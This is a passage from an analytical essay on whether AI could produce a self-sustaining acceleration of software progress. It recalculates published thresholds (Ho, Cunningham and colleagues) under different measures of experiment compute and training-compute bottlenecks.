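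Under the frontier-relative measure, progress would be slower while training runs kept growing, because additional chips would no longer provide more useful experiments. The condition for a taste-driven explosion does not include experiment compute, so the 38% would not change directly. But if the model's developers recalculated how quickly ideas become harder to find, slower growth in past experiments would give a lower rate and make such an explosion more likely. It is unclear which effect would be larger without running the model again.

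### Epoch AI's case for a training-compute bottleneck

Epoch AI's latest discussion of software progress, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, has no formal model and assumes no value for σ. It doesn't choose between the two measures, but it includes experiment compute because researchers have to test innovations at scale, and that reason fits the frontier-relative measure better.

Ho adds a bottleneck that neither measure includes, which is growth in training compute. Progress needs this growth as well as research if much of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent innovations in ever larger models. He says existing models count either research effort alone or research effort and experiment compute, and he knows of none that explicitly includes larger training runs as a source of software progress. In that case, these models would exaggerate what researchers can achieve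 on fixed hardware.

Ho's estimate of the pace of progress, by contrast, would raise the estimated returns to research. Earlier studies assumed that software efficiency tripled every year, while Ho estimates that it grows tenfold. He expects this change to raise the returns several-fold, but they are a ratio of logarithmic growth rates, so replacing 3 with 10 and leaving everything else alone would only roughly double them.

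Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question. He still gives about a 15% chance to software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year. He suspects that innovations with very large benefits at a fixed training scale are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. But he thinks improvements in data might avoid the bottleneck.

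If total experiment compute limits research, a shortage of large experiments would matter less, and an explosion would be more likely than Ho expects. The other bottleneck, training compute, would remain, because a laboratory could learn a lot from small experiments and still lack the compute to train models that benefit from its discoveries.

### The 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

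Cunningham and colleagues published the most recent calibration in September 2026. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger claim that capabilities would become infinite in finite time.

Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities is above 1:

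(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The estimate of the returns to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research effort includes researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. The estimate assumes that headcount grows roughly threefold a year. It uses the 3.3-fold growth of the world's stock of AI chips as a guide to growth in experiment compute, and rounds this to threefold as well. Research effort therefore also triples, which gives returns of 1.

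They leave out the compute that runs AI researchers because its share of spending is unknown and was probably small when other researchers estimated efficiency growth. Recent growth in this compute could lower the returns. For example, if it made up 10% of spending and grew tenfold a year, the returns would be 0.9.

The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A regression on past models suggests that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which gives a response of 6.5 in their equation.

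With returns of 1, each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

The gain so far seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. Research would have had to become about 11 times as productive for the gain to average 15%.

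Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening yet, but that AI's contribution to research is growing and could soon pass the threshold, though they give no probability of their own.

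### Recalculating the threshold

Estimating the growth of experiment compute from the growth of the chip stock means using the total measure. The calibration does not account for the doubt expressed in the paper about whether research needs more experiment compute as training compute grows.

The split of research spending between labour and experiments had little effect on the original calculation, because researchers and compute grew at the same rate, but it matters under the frontier-relative measure. If labour has a third of the spending and the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, research effort grows only a third as fast. The returns then rise to 3, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 5% per ECI point.

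The comparison that puts the current 9% above the threshold is misleading, because the reported gains are mostly in people's productivity and labour is only part of research effort. The economists themselves point out that research output usually rises by less than these gains. With a third of the weight on labour and a σ of 1, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

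The last column of the table shows how much more productive researchers would need to have become over the 16 points.

| Past growth in experiments | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per point | Gain in researchers' productivity needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year (total measure) | 1 | 15% | About 1,600-fold |
| None (frontier-relative measure) | 3 | 5% | About 12-fold |
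| Down by a quarter each year (frontier-relative measure) | 6.3 | 2.4% | About 3-fold |

The reported fourfold gain is too small to meet the condition in the first two rows but large enough in the third. A decline of a quarter each year is closer to the worldwide estimate than to the estimate for a leading laboratory. So whether the condition already appears to hold could depend on whether experiments are counted by firm or worldwide.

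The calculation in the last column assumes that σ is 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume a value for σ, because their condition requires only the current response of research effort to capabilities. But if σ is near zero, this response would soon fall to almost nothing, and even returns of 6.3 would not sustain an acceleration.

The paper also suggests estimating the response by multiplying the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a factor, γ, that compares the value of more capable researchers with the value of more copies. Existing estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. With γ in that range, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and roughly 17% to 34% to reach a 5% threshold. Laboratories do not publish this share, and the estimates of γ are old and combine two separate studies.

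### Past progress depended on growing compute

Cunningham and colleagues, discussing evidence against an acceleration, warn that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital could slow that growth. They distinguish two reasons why slower compute growth might matter: more research labour may need more experiment compute, as Whitfill and Wu suggest, and better algorithms may need larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

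The second reason would weaken the forecast under either measure. The response of 6.5 depends on an improvement in algorithms being worth as much as an equal increase in training compute. If half the benefit of the improvement appeared only in larger models, the response on fixed hardware would be about 3.25 and the threshold would double, to about 31% under the total measure or 10% under the frontier-relative measure with a constant number of experiments.

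But algorithmic progress may depend on scale less than the past suggests. An appendix to the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because compute was growing, which gave them little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers could focus on those algorithms and test them at the scale where they would be used.

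The appendix also describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results improved little after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The model stayed small throughout, so a growing need for compute per experiment cannot explain why the agents' progress slowed. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that current AI agents can run out of useful ideas even when experiments remain cheap.

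The paper's fuller model also includes economic feedback, in which more capable AI earns more money and its developer buys more chips. The calibration omits this feedback because it would probably work more slowly than the software loop. The new chips would support more experiments under the total measure, but under the frontier-relative measure they would do so only if the developer's largest training run grew proportionally less than its chip supply. A larger run would still make the developer's models more capable.
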